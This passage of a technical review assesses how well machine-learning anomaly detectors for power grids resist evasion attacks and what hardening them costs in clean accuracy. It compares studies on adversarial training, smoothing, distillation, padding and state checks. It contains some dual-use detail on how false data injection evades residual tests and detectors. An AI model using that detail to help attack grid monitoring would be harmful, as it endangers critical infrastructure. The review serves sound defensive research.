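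The drop in accuracy may also understate the danger. Mutua and colleagues combined the altered samples with benign test data. If half the final test set was unaltered benign data, the whole loss came from the other half, and a 22.6-point drop in accuracy means that recall on attacks fell by about 45 points. The recall they report can't be used to check this, because it equals the accuracy exactly on clean data and under FGSM, which suggests that they averaged it over both classes.

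The F1 scores give the same ranking, but XGBoost's score seems inconsistent with its accuracy. At the tiny budget of 0.001, its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while its accuracy fell by only two points, to 92.4%. If the test set was still balanced, that accuracy would imply an F1 of at least 0.91. Either the mix of samples changed or the researchers averaged the scores differently.

The feasibility of the attacks is a greater weakness. Mutua and colleagues criticise earlier work for attacks that could not happen on a real network, yet their own example of altered data would be easy to spot. The four relays originally measured frequencies between 59.984 and 59.988 hertz. After the mildest JSMA change, the readings ranged from 60.059 to 60.468 hertz. Frequency should normally be almost the same at four points on a small, connected grid, so an ordinary consistency check would detect a spread about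 a hundred times wider than before. With stronger changes, the readings exceeded 62 hertz, far outside the normal range. The paper presents these values as evidence of possible harm, but they would also attract an operator's attention.

The attacks were not tailored to the defender's models, either. A change developed on one model may happen to work better on a random forest than on XGBoost, and an attacker who knew the detector could perhaps reduce the accuracy of both much further. The table is good evidence of a detector's accuracy against an outsider or a moderately informed insider, but weaker evidence of its accuracy in the worst case.

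### Forecasters of household demand

The best support for the between-models claim comes from a study of electricity use in a single home, Madabhushi and Dewri's *On the Impact of Model Tolerance in Power Grid Anomaly Detection Systems*. It examines attacks in which someone takes control of household appliances and uses them to draw extra power. If enough homes are attacked, the sudden demand can disturb the grid. The detector forecasts each minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes.

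Three networks were trained on readings from 2007 and most of 2008 and tested on all of 2009. Then 2,000 versions of the test data were created by adding 1 to 100 kilowatts of load in 5% to 100% of the minutes.

| Network | Forecasting error (kW) | Attacks it tended to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) | 0.099 | Those in more than about 70% of minutes, whatever the load |
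| LSTM | 0.114 | Frequent attacks with small loads, and some with large loads |
| CNN-LSTM (convolutional layers followed by an LSTM) | 0.145 | Very frequent attacks with smaller loads |

The perceptron was the best forecaster and missed a wide range of attacks, while the CNN-LSTM was the worst forecaster and the hardest to evade. This matches the claim that more accurate models are easier to fool than less accurate ones.

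One possible explanation is that an accurate forecaster follows recent readings closely. A forecaster that repeated the last reading would often do well on minute-by-minute data, but it would also forecast a false level of demand after just one false reading. Madabhushi and Dewri suggest that all three networks adapted in this way when most of the minutes contained extra load. They did not test whether the perceptron adapted more than the others.

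The anomaly score also made frequent attacks harder for all three networks to detect. The score is the forecast error divided by the average of all earlier errors, so a frequent attack raises that average and lowers its own score. Suppose the attack causes the same error in half the minutes and the other errors are negligible. The average is then half the attack's error, and each attacked minute scores 2, however large the load. If 80% of minutes are attacked, the score is only 1.25, not far above the perceptron's chosen threshold of 0.92. This helps explain why the size of the load made so little difference to the perceptron, but not why the networks differed, since they all used the same formula.

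The thresholds make the comparison less convincing. The perceptron and the CNN-LSTM used the 80th percentile of normal scores as their threshold, and the LSTM used the 70th, which implies false-alarm rates of 20% and 30% on normal data. A 20% rate would produce 288 false alarms a day in one home. The rates also changed once the test data contained attacks, because altered readings affected the forecasts for later, normal minutes. Nobody would run a detector at these thresholds, and the networks might rank differently at a usable one.

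Unequal false-alarm rates can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve, and anomalies score on average 2 standard deviations higher with one detector and 1.5 higher with another. If both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the better detector catches 37% of anomalies and the worse one 20%. If the worse detector's false-alarm rate is 20% while the better one's stays at 1%, the worse detector catches 75% and appears twice as good.

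The study compares forecasting accuracy with recall. The extra load is real demand that the meter reports correctly, and nobody falsifies the readings to hide it, so the detection rates are recall for anomalies of various sizes and frequencies. The CNN-LSTM was the worst forecaster but had high recall at most of the thresholds. It may therefore have been the most accurate detector of the three, in which case accuracy and safety did not conflict.

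The results still matter for security, because an attacker could choose a pattern of load that the detector tends to miss. They show most clearly that a low forecasting error does not guarantee high recall. In the example with two power-flow forecasters, the better one caught more false readings because the example assumed its inputs were sound. In the household data, the false level also enters the inputs, so good forecasts of the next minute can make the attack look normal.

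### Detectors tested alone

Many studies attack only one detector, so no single one of them can be used to rank models. Two further experiments show why comparing results across these studies does not work either.

In *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues (2024) tested an autoencoder that protects an overcurrent relay, which trips when the current is too high. Their simulated grid links a power plant to the wider network by four transmission lines. They first carried out two plain attacks, changing the settings of a measuring device and injecting false high currents. Without a detector, both attacks caused the relay to disconnect a healthy line. The autoencoder identified these attacks with 100% precision and recall. An attacker who knew the autoencoder then evaded it every time with false currents that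 would still trip the relay.

A perfect clean score cannot show which detector is safer, because any other detector that recognised the same two crude attacks would also score 100%, although it might be much safer or no safer. A simpler version of the attack failed to get past the autoencoder, however, and Khaw and colleagues concluded that utilities should keep the details of such models confidential.

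In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (2022), Tian, Wang and colleagues trained a CNN to sort simulated voltage and current signals into 17 types, such as normal, sag, swell and flicker. It labelled 98.5% of clean signals correctly. When an attacker who knew the network changed each signal by an average of 0.5% of its size, accuracy fell to 2.1%.

The table adds three experiments on single detectors from earlier in this report, in order of clean performance.

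| Experiment | Attacker's knowledge | Clean result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No access to the network | 97.5% accuracy | 67.5% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Full knowledge of the detector and readings | 98.3% accuracy | No false readings detected |
| Tian and colleagues | Full knowledge of the network | 98.5% accuracy | 2.1% accuracy |
| Niazazari and Livani | No access to the network | 99.5% accuracy | 76% of altered recordings fooled it |
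| Khaw and colleagues | Full knowledge of the network | 100% precision and recall | No attacks detected |

The attacker's knowledge explains these results better than clean accuracy does. The three detectors that failed almost completely faced attackers who knew them in full, while the two that kept some accuracy faced attackers who had to work from other models. Under attack, the detector with the lowest clean accuracy did best and the one with a perfect clean score detected nothing, which could be taken as support for the between-models claim. But the clean results differ by only 2.5 points and come from different tasks, so they could hardly account for such a large difference under attack.

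Tian and colleagues' experiment confirms how much the attacker's knowledge matters, because it tests the same detector with and without that knowledge. When the attacker knew the network, a tailored attack made the CNN mislabel 98% of signals. When the attacker developed the same kind of attack on a substitute, the CNN mislabelled only 3.5% to 5.3%. A universal disturbance, a single fixed pattern added to every signal, caused about 74% of signals to be mislabelled with full knowledge and 73% to 76% without it. The tailored attack was therefore more dangerous than the universal one only when the attacker knew the network.

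If the ranking of attacks can reverse in this way, the ranking of detectors may also depend on which attack researchers choose. Tian and colleagues also found that FGSM, the main attack in the testbed comparison, needed changes averaging 77% of a signal's size to fool the CNN 88% of the time. Their tailored attack fooled it more often with changes about 150 times smaller.

### How far the comparisons settle the question

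The three comparisons cover ten detectors. Under attack, the most accurate network on PMU data had the lowest error, and the most accurate classifier on the testbed remained the most accurate. But the best forecaster of household demand was the easiest to evade. On this evidence, a detector's accuracy on clean data does not reliably predict whether it is easier or harder to fool than the others.

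The testbed study deserves the most weight because it measured the same quantity with and without an attack. However, its models differed widely in clean accuracy, and a ten-point lead is harder for an attack to reverse than the half-point lead between the best two PMU networks. Operators are more likely to be choosing between good detectors with similar clean accuracy, since they would normally discard one as poor as naive Bayes before considering its safety. Differences in how those detectors respond to an attack can easily determine which is safer.

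A stricter experiment would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate and attack each one with feasible methods adapted to it. It would train each model several times, because two copies of the same network can differ in both accuracy and resistance to attack. It would also count both the anomalies missed and the false alarms triggered under attack. Without such results for a given set of detectors, an operator has no good reason to reject the most accurate one as fragile, or to trust it before testing it against attacks.

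## What hardening a detector costs in ordinary accuracy

The hardening claim is that hardening a detector lowers its accuracy on clean data. To test this, researchers need to measure the same detector before and after hardening, both on clean data and under attack. Many grid studies report only the results under attack.

A good result under attack also means little unless an adaptive attacker has tried to find new altered readings that evade the hardened detector. Otherwise, hardening may have stopped only the old ones, and new ones might be just as easy to find.

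### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a detector on the most damaging changes to its input data that engineers can find. The changes they allow in the search determine what the detector learns to resist. Unlike TRADES, the basic version has no weight that lets engineers choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

Hoque and colleagues applied it to their random forest, which had a macro-F1 of 0.96 on clean data. The attacker could move each input by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. Most of the attacks changed only the 22 physical inputs, but a joint attack also changed the 12 network inputs.

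| Attack | Macro-F1, ordinary forest | Macro-F1, hardened forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| PGD, developed on a substitute network | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive, physical inputs only | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive, all inputs (joint) | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training recovered about half of the performance lost to the adaptive attack and a third of that lost to the joint attack. PGD did no more damage than random search, because a forest has no gradient and the substitute model's gradient did little to help find effective attacks. If the researchers had tested only PGD, the detector would have seemed modestly vulnerable, and training would have seemed to fix the problem almost completely.

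The hardened forest has no reported score on clean data, so the reduction in ordinary accuracy is uncertain. An attack rarely improves a detector's score, which suggests that the forest's clean score was at least the 0.93 measured under random search. If so, hardening lowered the score by no more than about 0.03 from the unhardened forest's 0.96. But the 0.96 comes from shuffled data, and the unhardened forest scored only 0.80 to 0.88 when the test data came from after the training period. Hardening might lower the score by more or less under those conditions.

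### Training on feasible attacks

The attacks in the table are feature-space attacks. Hoque and colleagues also hardened a forest against feasible attacks on the simulated 14-bus grid. The attacker chose a false state of the grid, and the matching readings came from the linear grid model, so every altered snapshot passed the residual test. The attacker searched these false states for ones that the forest would label normal.

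Obeying the physics weakened the attack only a little. With all lines metered, the attack cut the detector's macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33. A detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0.33 on test data split evenly between two classes.

The researchers then left some lines unmetered, which gave the attacker more freedom. The forest's clean macro-F1 was 0.89, and the attack reduced its recall to 0.26. Retraining on feasible attacks, including some that the search had found, raised recall to 0.53 and lowered the clean macro-F1 to 0.84. This directly supports the hardening claim, because both clean scores come from the same detector before and after hardening. The 0.05 drop is probably not due to chance, because clean scores differed by at most 0.025 across 15 different splits of the data for the fully metered grid.

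Hardening doubled the forest's recall, but the loss of 0.05 means that it mislabels about five more windows in every hundred on evenly split data. If the extra errors fell equally on normal and attacked windows, the false-alarm rate would rise by about five percentage points. A detector that scored a window every half-minute would then raise roughly 144 more false alarms a day. Engineers could remove them by raising the alarm threshold, but they would lose some of the added recall. A comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate would show how much of the gain remains.

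Hoque and colleagues do not say whether the attacker created new attacks against the retrained forests in either experiment. If not, the scores after retraining overstate how well the forests resist attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the trained model as it is and changes how engineers use it. They make many copies of a window, add different random noise to each, and take the label that the model gives most often:

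g(x) = the label c for which f(x + u) = c is most likely

The noise u is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker has to change the labels of most of the noisy copies instead of the label of one window.

The method also comes with a guarantee, or certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than half, then no change with a 2-norm below

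R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, engineers estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

The certificate guarantees that small changes to the input will not change the label, but the label may still be wrong. If the model mistakes an attack for normal operation, that error can be certified too. The certificate also applies to one window at a time, so there is no certified macro-F1 for the detector as a whole, and it does not cover large changes that obey the physics.

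The certified radius R can also be small. Hoque and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.10, which gives an R of about 0.23 if 99% of the noisy copies agree. Their attacker could move 22 physical inputs by 0.10 each, a 2-norm of 0.47. If both figures use the same units, the certificate covers only about half the distance the attacker could move the inputs, even for a window with nearly unanimous votes. More noise would increase R but also blur the differences between classes, which would reduce clean accuracy.

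The smoothed forest scored 0.80 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.67 without smoothing and 0.82 with adversarial training. Hoque and colleagues report that smoothing reduced accuracy on normal windows, raising the false-alarm rate to 9.1%. They give no earlier rate for comparison, but their results for the unsmoothed forest imply about the same rate. That forest correctly labelled 91% of normal windows in a test on a quarter of the data. A quarter of the 352 normal windows is 88, and eight errors would produce both figures. Smoothing may therefore have reduced ordinary accuracy very little, if at all, at this noise level. A false-alarm rate of 9.1% would still be far too high for a control room.

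Voting over many noisy copies also takes longer. At the reported 0.3 milliseconds per window, 1,000 copies would take about 0.3 seconds, which just fits into a half-second window.

### Defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, engineers train one network on the original labels and then train a second one to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They make these probabilities less extreme by raising a setting called the temperature, T. The network calculates a raw score z for each class, and the probability of the class is proportional to exp(z/T). If there are two classes, with scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.995% at T = 1 but only 62% at T = 20.

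After training, engineers set T back to 1. The second network learned to give sensible probabilities after dividing its scores by 20, so its scores are now about 20 times too large. A gap of 200 between two scores gives the less likely class a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack such as FGSM has no direction to follow.

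Distillation leaves the boundary between the classes as close to the data as before. Carlini and Wagner (2017) calculated the gradient from the raw scores, where it had not vanished, and fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore bypass it.

Distillation has little support even in weaker tests on grid data. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences for a neural network that detects false data injection. With a form of distillation, the network's detection rate for altered samples rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on three simulated grids and by half a point on a fourth. In the study by Cali and colleagues, distillation made two of the four PMU forecasters easier to disturb with large changes.

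### Padding the input

Li and colleagues, who developed the physics-constrained attacks described earlier, also proposed a defence that pads the detector's input with random values. A change that an attacker works out for one arrangement of the input may fail on another. Riya, Hoque and colleagues' *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (2023) builds on this idea by training the network on several padded versions of each sample. The extra versions are meant to preserve accuracy when the padding is large. Small grids need large padding because they have few readings, such as the 20 in the 14-bus case.

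In the 2026 version, the padding is chosen more carefully. A tree-based model finds the readings that matter least for the decision, and for every sample the detector draws new extra values, or pseudo-features, from the usual distribution of those readings. Riya and colleagues tested each defence on 1,000 altered samples, and the table gives the share that the detector caught.

| Defence | 14-bus | 30-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus |
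|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Distillation | 45.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Padding with zeros | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Padding with pseudo-features | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Padding looks far better than adversarial training, and Riya and colleagues describe padding's effect on clean accuracy as negligible. Padding also takes little computing time, whereas adversarial training took 35 seconds instead of 10.

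The attacker knew the network and its training data but not the padding. An attack designed for one network often fails on another, even without a defence. When Tian and colleagues' attacker used a substitute network to design the attack, their undefended network mislabelled only 3.5% to 5.3% of signals. The padded detectors missed a similar share of altered samples, 4% to 8%. Much of padding's apparent success could therefore come from attacks designed for the wrong network.

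The comparison with zero padding supports the same conclusion. Riya and colleagues introduced pseudo-features because an informed attacker could exploit fixed padding, but against this attacker the two kinds of padding differed by at most about one percentage point. Since the test did not clearly separate the supposedly stronger defence from the weaker one, it provides little evidence about how well either works. Riya and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

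Such an attacker might look for one change that works with most random paddings. This could succeed for the same reason that padding reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. The extra values imitate unimportant readings, so the network can classify normal data well while giving little weight to them. They would then also do little to disrupt an attack.

Riya and colleagues' mathematical argument that padding exposes stealthy false data injection does not hold. They treat the padding as extra columns in the grid matrix H and correctly note that this changes which alterations leave the residual unchanged. But extra columns only enlarge the set of such alterations, because an attack of the form Hc still matches the larger matrix if the attacker gives the new columns a weight of zero. Any benefit from padding therefore has to come from the neural network, not from the residual test.

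### Hardening autoencoders

Adversarial training has to be adapted for autoencoders because they learn only from normal data, so there are no labelled attacks to alter. Two studies from 2024 approached this problem in nearly opposite ways.

*Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (2024) is about protecting power transformers. A differential relay compares the current entering a transformer with the current leaving it, and disconnects the transformer if they differ too much. An attacker could falsify the readings to make the relay disconnect a healthy transformer. When the relay is about to act, an autoencoder checks whether the readings look like a genuine fault. The "normal" data here are therefore readings from faults, which the researchers simulated.

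The researchers hardened the autoencoder by altering random sequences until the model accepted them as genuine, then training it to reconstruct those sequences as badly as possible. They did this for four kinds of model and three attack methods: PGD, JSMA and DeepFool, which moves a sample step by step towards the nearest point on the decision boundary. The models caught none of the altered sequences before hardening, but afterwards they caught all of the new sequences made with the method used in training.

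The effect on ordinary accuracy depended on the model. Every model still caught all the ordinary attacks, and a convolutional autoencoder kept its precision of 100% with each of the three methods. But the precision of a linear autoencoder fell sharply after training with PGD or DeepFool. The researchers had warned that adversarial training can reduce performance if a model lacks capacity, and the linear model had the least capacity of the four.

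Lower precision could be dangerous in this application. A false alarm means the detector has classified a real fault as fake, and if a utility let the detector block the relay, the faulty transformer would stay connected.

The perfect score may overstate the gain from hardening. The test sequences seem to come from attacks on the original models, not from attacks adapted to the hardened ones. Training with one attack method also did not always protect against another. Linear and LSTM autoencoders hardened with PGD remained vulnerable to JSMA, although training with JSMA protected all four models against all three methods. The procedure for altering sequences does not check that they would still trip the relay, so some of them might be harmless in practice.

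In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024) used simulated data from a water distribution system instead of a grid. Their test was stricter because the attacker knew each trained model and developed a new attack for it. To harden the detector, they altered normal data and trained the autoencoder to recover the original. An alternative that needed less computation, sensitivity-based training, added random noise to the data and penalised the model if its compressed version of the data changed.

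The attacker tried to disguise 407 attack samples. The table gives the share that the detector still caught.

| Inputs the attacker could change | Original | Adversarially trained | Sensitivity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training made the detector worse in four of the five cases. Its F1 on clean data barely changed, going from 0.668 to 0.678, a difference Flatscher and colleagues attribute to chance. Sensitivity-based training lowered the clean-data F1 slightly, to 0.656, and did not consistently help either.

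They also measured the average size of the change needed to hide an attack. By that measure, adversarial training looked better in three of the five cases, and with all inputs available the average rose by 75%. But the average covers only successful attacks, so it can rise even when the detector gets worse. For example, 80 attacks might succeed against the original detector with changes of size 1. If the same 80 succeed against the hardened detector with changes of the same size, and five more succeed with changes of size 10, the average rises to about 1.5 even though the hardened detector misses more attacks.

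In the row for a single input, the average change was almost zero, around 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the original model. This suggests that the detector already missed most of these samples before anyone altered them. If so, the 60.9% is close to its ordinary recall, which an attacker who could change every input reduced to about 23%.

### Hardening forecasters

Madabhushi and Dewri suspected in an earlier study of household demand that forecasting models missed attacks because they adapted to the false level of consumption. They confirmed this in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (2025) and tried to prevent it. When they added up to 50 kilowatts to the input, the plain neural network's forecasts also rose to as much as 50 kilowatts, while the LSTM's reached about 14 and the CNN-LSTM's about 8.

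Unlike the usual method, their training changes only the last of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, about as much as a large household device might draw. They used FGSM, BIM or PGD to choose the direction of the change. They altered 5% of the training examples this way and kept the true consumption as the correct answer, so the network learns not to follow a sudden jump. For the home they had studied before, the table shows recall and, after the slash, the false-alarm rate.

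| Network | Original | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 55.3% / 48.4% | 98.6% / 5.0% | 98.5% / 5.1% | 98.6% / 4.6% |
| LSTM | 51.4% / 44.1% | 95.1% / 12.2% | 45.2% / 18.7% | 55.7% / 38.7% |
| CNN-LSTM | 96.4% / 5.9% | 96.1% / 5.3% | 96.2% / 5.3% | 96.3% / 5.3% |

Data from homes in Mexico and Norway showed a similar pattern. The plain network started out little better than chance and improved greatly, while the CNN-LSTM was already good and hardly changed. Hardening a poor detector therefore achieved about as much as choosing a better one. More elaborate training did not always help, since BIM reduced the LSTM's recall while the simpler FGSM almost doubled it.

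These results do not measure adversarial safety in the strict sense, because the attacker knew nothing about the detector and never adapted to it. Training the plain network on randomly chosen surges worked about as well as training it on FGSM, BIM or PGD attacks, so most of its improvement came from learning to ignore jumps in consumption. When the extra load increased gradually, the hardened network's recall was only about 80%.

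The false-alarm rates are not enough to determine how much hardening reduces accuracy on clean data. As in the earlier study, attacks raise the average error used to calculate the anomaly score, which makes normal minutes look less suspicious. Without an attack, the plain network's threshold again implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

The hardened networks also tended to underestimate power use, and Madabhushi and Dewri warn that genuine surges could cause false alarms. After hardening, the plain network's forecasts stayed below 5 kilowatts. If a family bought an electric car that charges at 7 kilowatts, the detector might report an attack every night. A test on homes that acquire such devices would measure these false alarms better than more simulated attacks would.

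### Adding physics-based checks

The methods so far change how a model learns or makes decisions. Engineers can also give the detector better data about the grid, which might improve both detection and adversarial safety.

Hoque and colleagues tried this with a check on the estimated state of the 14-bus grid. The state has 27 variables, but loads and power flows tie them together, so six directions of variation were enough to describe it well in normal operation. The check measures how far each new state lies outside these six directions and keeps a running total. It catches a false state that is physically possible but unlike the grid's usual ones, which the residual test cannot do.

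They compared it with their forecasting test, using a false voltage angle that grew slowly. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Growth of the false angle per step | Forecasting test | State check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% |

The forecasting test adapts to slow changes, but the state check responds to how far the state has moved, however long that took. The state check therefore caught more attacks at almost the same false-alarm rate, with no sign of a trade-off. On a larger, 118-bus grid, it caught only 48% of the slowest attacks, but the forecasting test caught just 14%.

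An attacker who knew about the check could try to keep the false state within the normal directions of variation. This is hard for an attacker who falsifies a single angle, because on average 88% of the change, measured by its squared size, falls outside those directions. An attacker who coordinates changes at many buses could do better, and Hoque and colleagues have not tested the check against such an attacker. Physics-based information alone does not make a detector safe. In the comparison by Islam and colleagues, the detector that used it did best overall but still missed 74% of attempts with the most effective attack.

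Running the detector also creates work for grid staff. The false-alarm rate is measured per sequence of readings, and sequences were 40 steps long on the 118-bus grid, so a rate of 5% would mean about one false alarm every 800 steps, or slightly more than one an hour if a step took four seconds. Engineers would need to recalculate the normal directions whenever new equipment or a different pattern of loads changed how the grid usually runs.

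### Changing the grid's own parameters

A moving-target defence makes the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. Stealthy false data injection relies on knowing the matrix H, which depends on the electrical properties of the lines. Some lines have equipment that can alter their reactance, the property that largely determines how power divides between parallel paths. If the operator changes the reactance without the attacker's knowledge, false readings that matched the grid before the change will no longer match it.

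Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations and each carries 100 megawatts. An attacker can add 30 megawatts to both readings without changing the residuals. The operator adjusts the lines so that the first carries 120 megawatts and the second 80. If the attacker still adds 30 to each, the readings become 150 and 110. The closest values that fit the new grid are about 155 and 103, which leaves residuals of roughly −5 and 7 megawatts. With meters accurate to about 1 megawatt, the residual test would raise an alarm. But an attacker who learned of the adjustment could avoid detection by adding 36 and 24 instead.

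The defence can therefore improve detection without raising the false-alarm rate, but only while the attacker's information is out of date. It also reduces transmission capacity. If each line can carry 120 megawatts, the pair can carry 240 when the power divides equally, but only 200 after the adjustment, because the first line reaches its limit sooner. On a real grid, the operator might have to run more expensive power plants to make up the difference.

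The adjustment could also affect a learned detector. A model trained on equal flows might treat flows of 120 and 80 as an anomaly, so engineers would have to retrain it for each setting or include many settings in its training data. Hoque and colleagues list moving-target defence as a priority for future research but did not test it.

### Gains and costs compared

In the grid experiment with the clearest before-and-after figures, hardening lowered macro-F1 by 0.05 and doubled recall under a feasible attack, which supports the claim that hardening reduces ordinary accuracy. Other studies report little or no loss, but they are weak evidence against that claim. Padding and the transformer autoencoders seem to offer large gains with almost no loss of accuracy, but neither was tested against an attacker who had adapted to them. In the water study, where the attacker did adapt, hardening caused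 no loss of accuracy but brought no consistent gain. The state check is the most promising exception because it uses information that the other tests lack, but it still needs to be tested against an attacker who coordinates changes at many buses.

| Defence | Gain under attack | Cost on clean data | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, random forest | Macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.82, or from 0.34 to 0.55 under the joint attack | Not measured; probably 0.03 or less | Strong attacks, but perhaps not repeated after hardening |
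| Training on feasible attacks, 14-bus grid | Recall from 0.26 to 0.53 | Macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.84 | Feasible attacks, but perhaps not repeated after hardening |
| Randomised smoothing | Macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.80 | False-alarm rate of 9.1%, about the same as without smoothing | Adaptive attack on one dataset |
| Distillation | 0.5 to 12 more points of altered samples caught | Not established | Weak; informed attackers can bypass it |
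| Pseudo-feature padding | 54 to 62 more points of altered samples caught | Described as negligible | Weak; the attacker did not know about the padding |
| Hardened transformer autoencoders | From none to all altered sequences caught | None for the convolutional model, large for the linear one | Weak; the attacks seem to predate hardening |
| Adversarially trained water-system autoencoder | Worse in four of five cases | None | Strong; new attacks on each model |
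| Hardened household forecasters | Recall from 55% to 99% for the plain network, almost no change for the CNN-LSTM | Not measured without attacks; genuine surges may cause false alarms | Weak; the attacker did not adapt |
| State check, 14-bus grid | Detection of the slowest attack from 10% to 100% | Almost no change in false alarms | Moderate; no coordinated attack on many buses |
| Moving-target defence | Exposes attackers with outdated knowledge of the grid | Lost transmission capacity and retraining | Worked example only |

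## Whether results carry over to other grids and other anomalies

Training on feasible attacks doubled a detector's recall on a 14-bus test grid, but most operators run grids with hundreds or thousands of buses. Even a result from an operator's own grid may stop holding when staff switch out a line or demand changes. It may also not hold for kinds of anomalies missing from the training data, or for attackers unlike the one in the experiment. Any of these changes can weaken a detector's resistance to attack without reducing its ordinary accuracy, so a reader has to check both.

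### Another grid

A detector trained on one grid usually won't work on another, although the method used to train it can. The state estimator that Hoque and colleagues simulated takes 72 readings on the 14-bus grid and 700 on the 118-bus grid, so a model built for the smaller grid could not process the larger grid's data. Researchers who report results for several grids therefore normally train a new detector on each. Similar scores across grids show that the method worked on each one, not that a detector trained on one would work on another.

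Hoque and colleagues tried their state check and forecasting test on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, again with a slowly growing false voltage angle. The table shows the share of 50 trials in which each test raised an alarm, with the earlier 14-bus results included for comparison.

| Growth per step | Forecasting test, 14-bus | State check, 14-bus | Forecasting test, 118-bus | State check, 118-bus |
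|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The state check again outperformed the forecasting test on the larger grid, but its score was no longer perfect. It wrongly flagged only one of 90 normal sequences there, compared with six for the forecasting test, so extra false alarms don't explain its lead.

A calculation had predicted that the state check would also catch nearly every attack on the 118-bus grid. The calculation assumed that the false readings shift the estimate by exactly the intended amount and that estimation errors follow a normal distribution. The full simulation solved the nonlinear equations at every step and did not rely on either assumption. The larger grid's estimates were also much noisier, which makes a small shift harder to detect.

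Hoque and colleagues have not established what caused the drop, but they suggest the attack may have been too small. On the 14-bus grid, the state check responds once the false angle reaches about 0.36°, and the slowest attack reached about 0.46° before the sequence ended. The 118-bus sequences lasted 40 steps, so the slowest attack could reach 0.8° at most. If noise raised the check's threshold, many attacks might have ended before reaching it. A longer simulation would help settle this. If the explanation is right, the check would eventually catch an attack that kept growing, and a patient attacker could hide only a small error.

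A design choice that works on a small grid can also fail on a larger one. Setting up the state check requires deciding how many directions of variation count as normal. A common rule is to keep enough to account for 99.9% of the variation in the data. On the 14-bus grid this gives 20 of 27, and the check caught slow attacks as well with 20 as with the six that Hoque and colleagues used. On the 118-bus grid the same rule gives 165 of 235, which made the false-alarm threshold badly wrong. Choosing the number by cross-validation on normal data gave eight and avoided the problem.

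The residual test was equally vulnerable on both grids, where stealthy false data injection shifted an estimated angle by about 4° without changing the residual. The cancellation behind the attack does not depend on grid size. How well the state check works depends on how noisy the estimates are, so an operator has to measure its performance again on each grid.

### What test grids leave out

The IEEE test systems are standard grid descriptions that let researchers compare results. The 14-bus and 118-bus systems represent parts of a power network in the American Midwest in 1962. They list the lines, generators and loads at a single moment, but not how demand changes over a day, where the meters are, how meter errors behave or what messages cross the control network. Researchers have to supply these details, and their choices affect how hard the anomalies are to find.

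In the 14-bus simulation by Hoque and colleagues, the loads follow a common slow cycle with random fluctuations, every type of meter has the same noise level, and there are no PMUs. Loads that move together could make the state check look better than it is, because normal operation would then follow only a few patterns. When the researchers gave the load at each bus its own rhythm, the number of directions that accounted for 99.9% of the variation rose only from five to six. This suggests that the physics of the grid, rather than the choice of loads, limits the number of patterns. But those loads were still synthetic, and Hoque and colleagues expect real daily and seasonal data to need somewhat more directions.

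Real data are hard to obtain because utilities have good reason to keep detailed grid models and recordings confidential, as these could help an attacker. Hoque and colleagues note that datasets pairing network traffic with physical measurements are rare and may omit the grid's layout. The team had to use three separate sources: paired recordings without a layout, simulated grids with simulated traffic, and real control traffic without physical measurements. They therefore could not test a combined detector against feasible attacks on one realistic system.

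### The same grid after a change

When a line goes out of service, power takes other paths, which changes the matrix H that links the state of the grid to the readings. The same demand then produces different readings. A detector trained on the old arrangement may mistake the new one for an attack or fail to recognise attacks on it. Engineers can retrain the detector, but they cannot prepare for every arrangement in advance. The 118-bus system has 186 lines and transformers, so it can lose two of them in 17,205 ways. Engineers also have no recorded attacks to train the detector on for arrangements that have never occurred.

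In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) looked for a quantity that behaves the same way after the grid's wiring changes. They studied attacks in which a neural network trained on past readings generates false ones that resemble normal operation. The ordinary residual test misses these attacks because it raises an alarm only when readings disagree too much. The network learns the repeatable patterns in the data and smooths out much of the random meter noise, so the false readings agree more closely than real ones.

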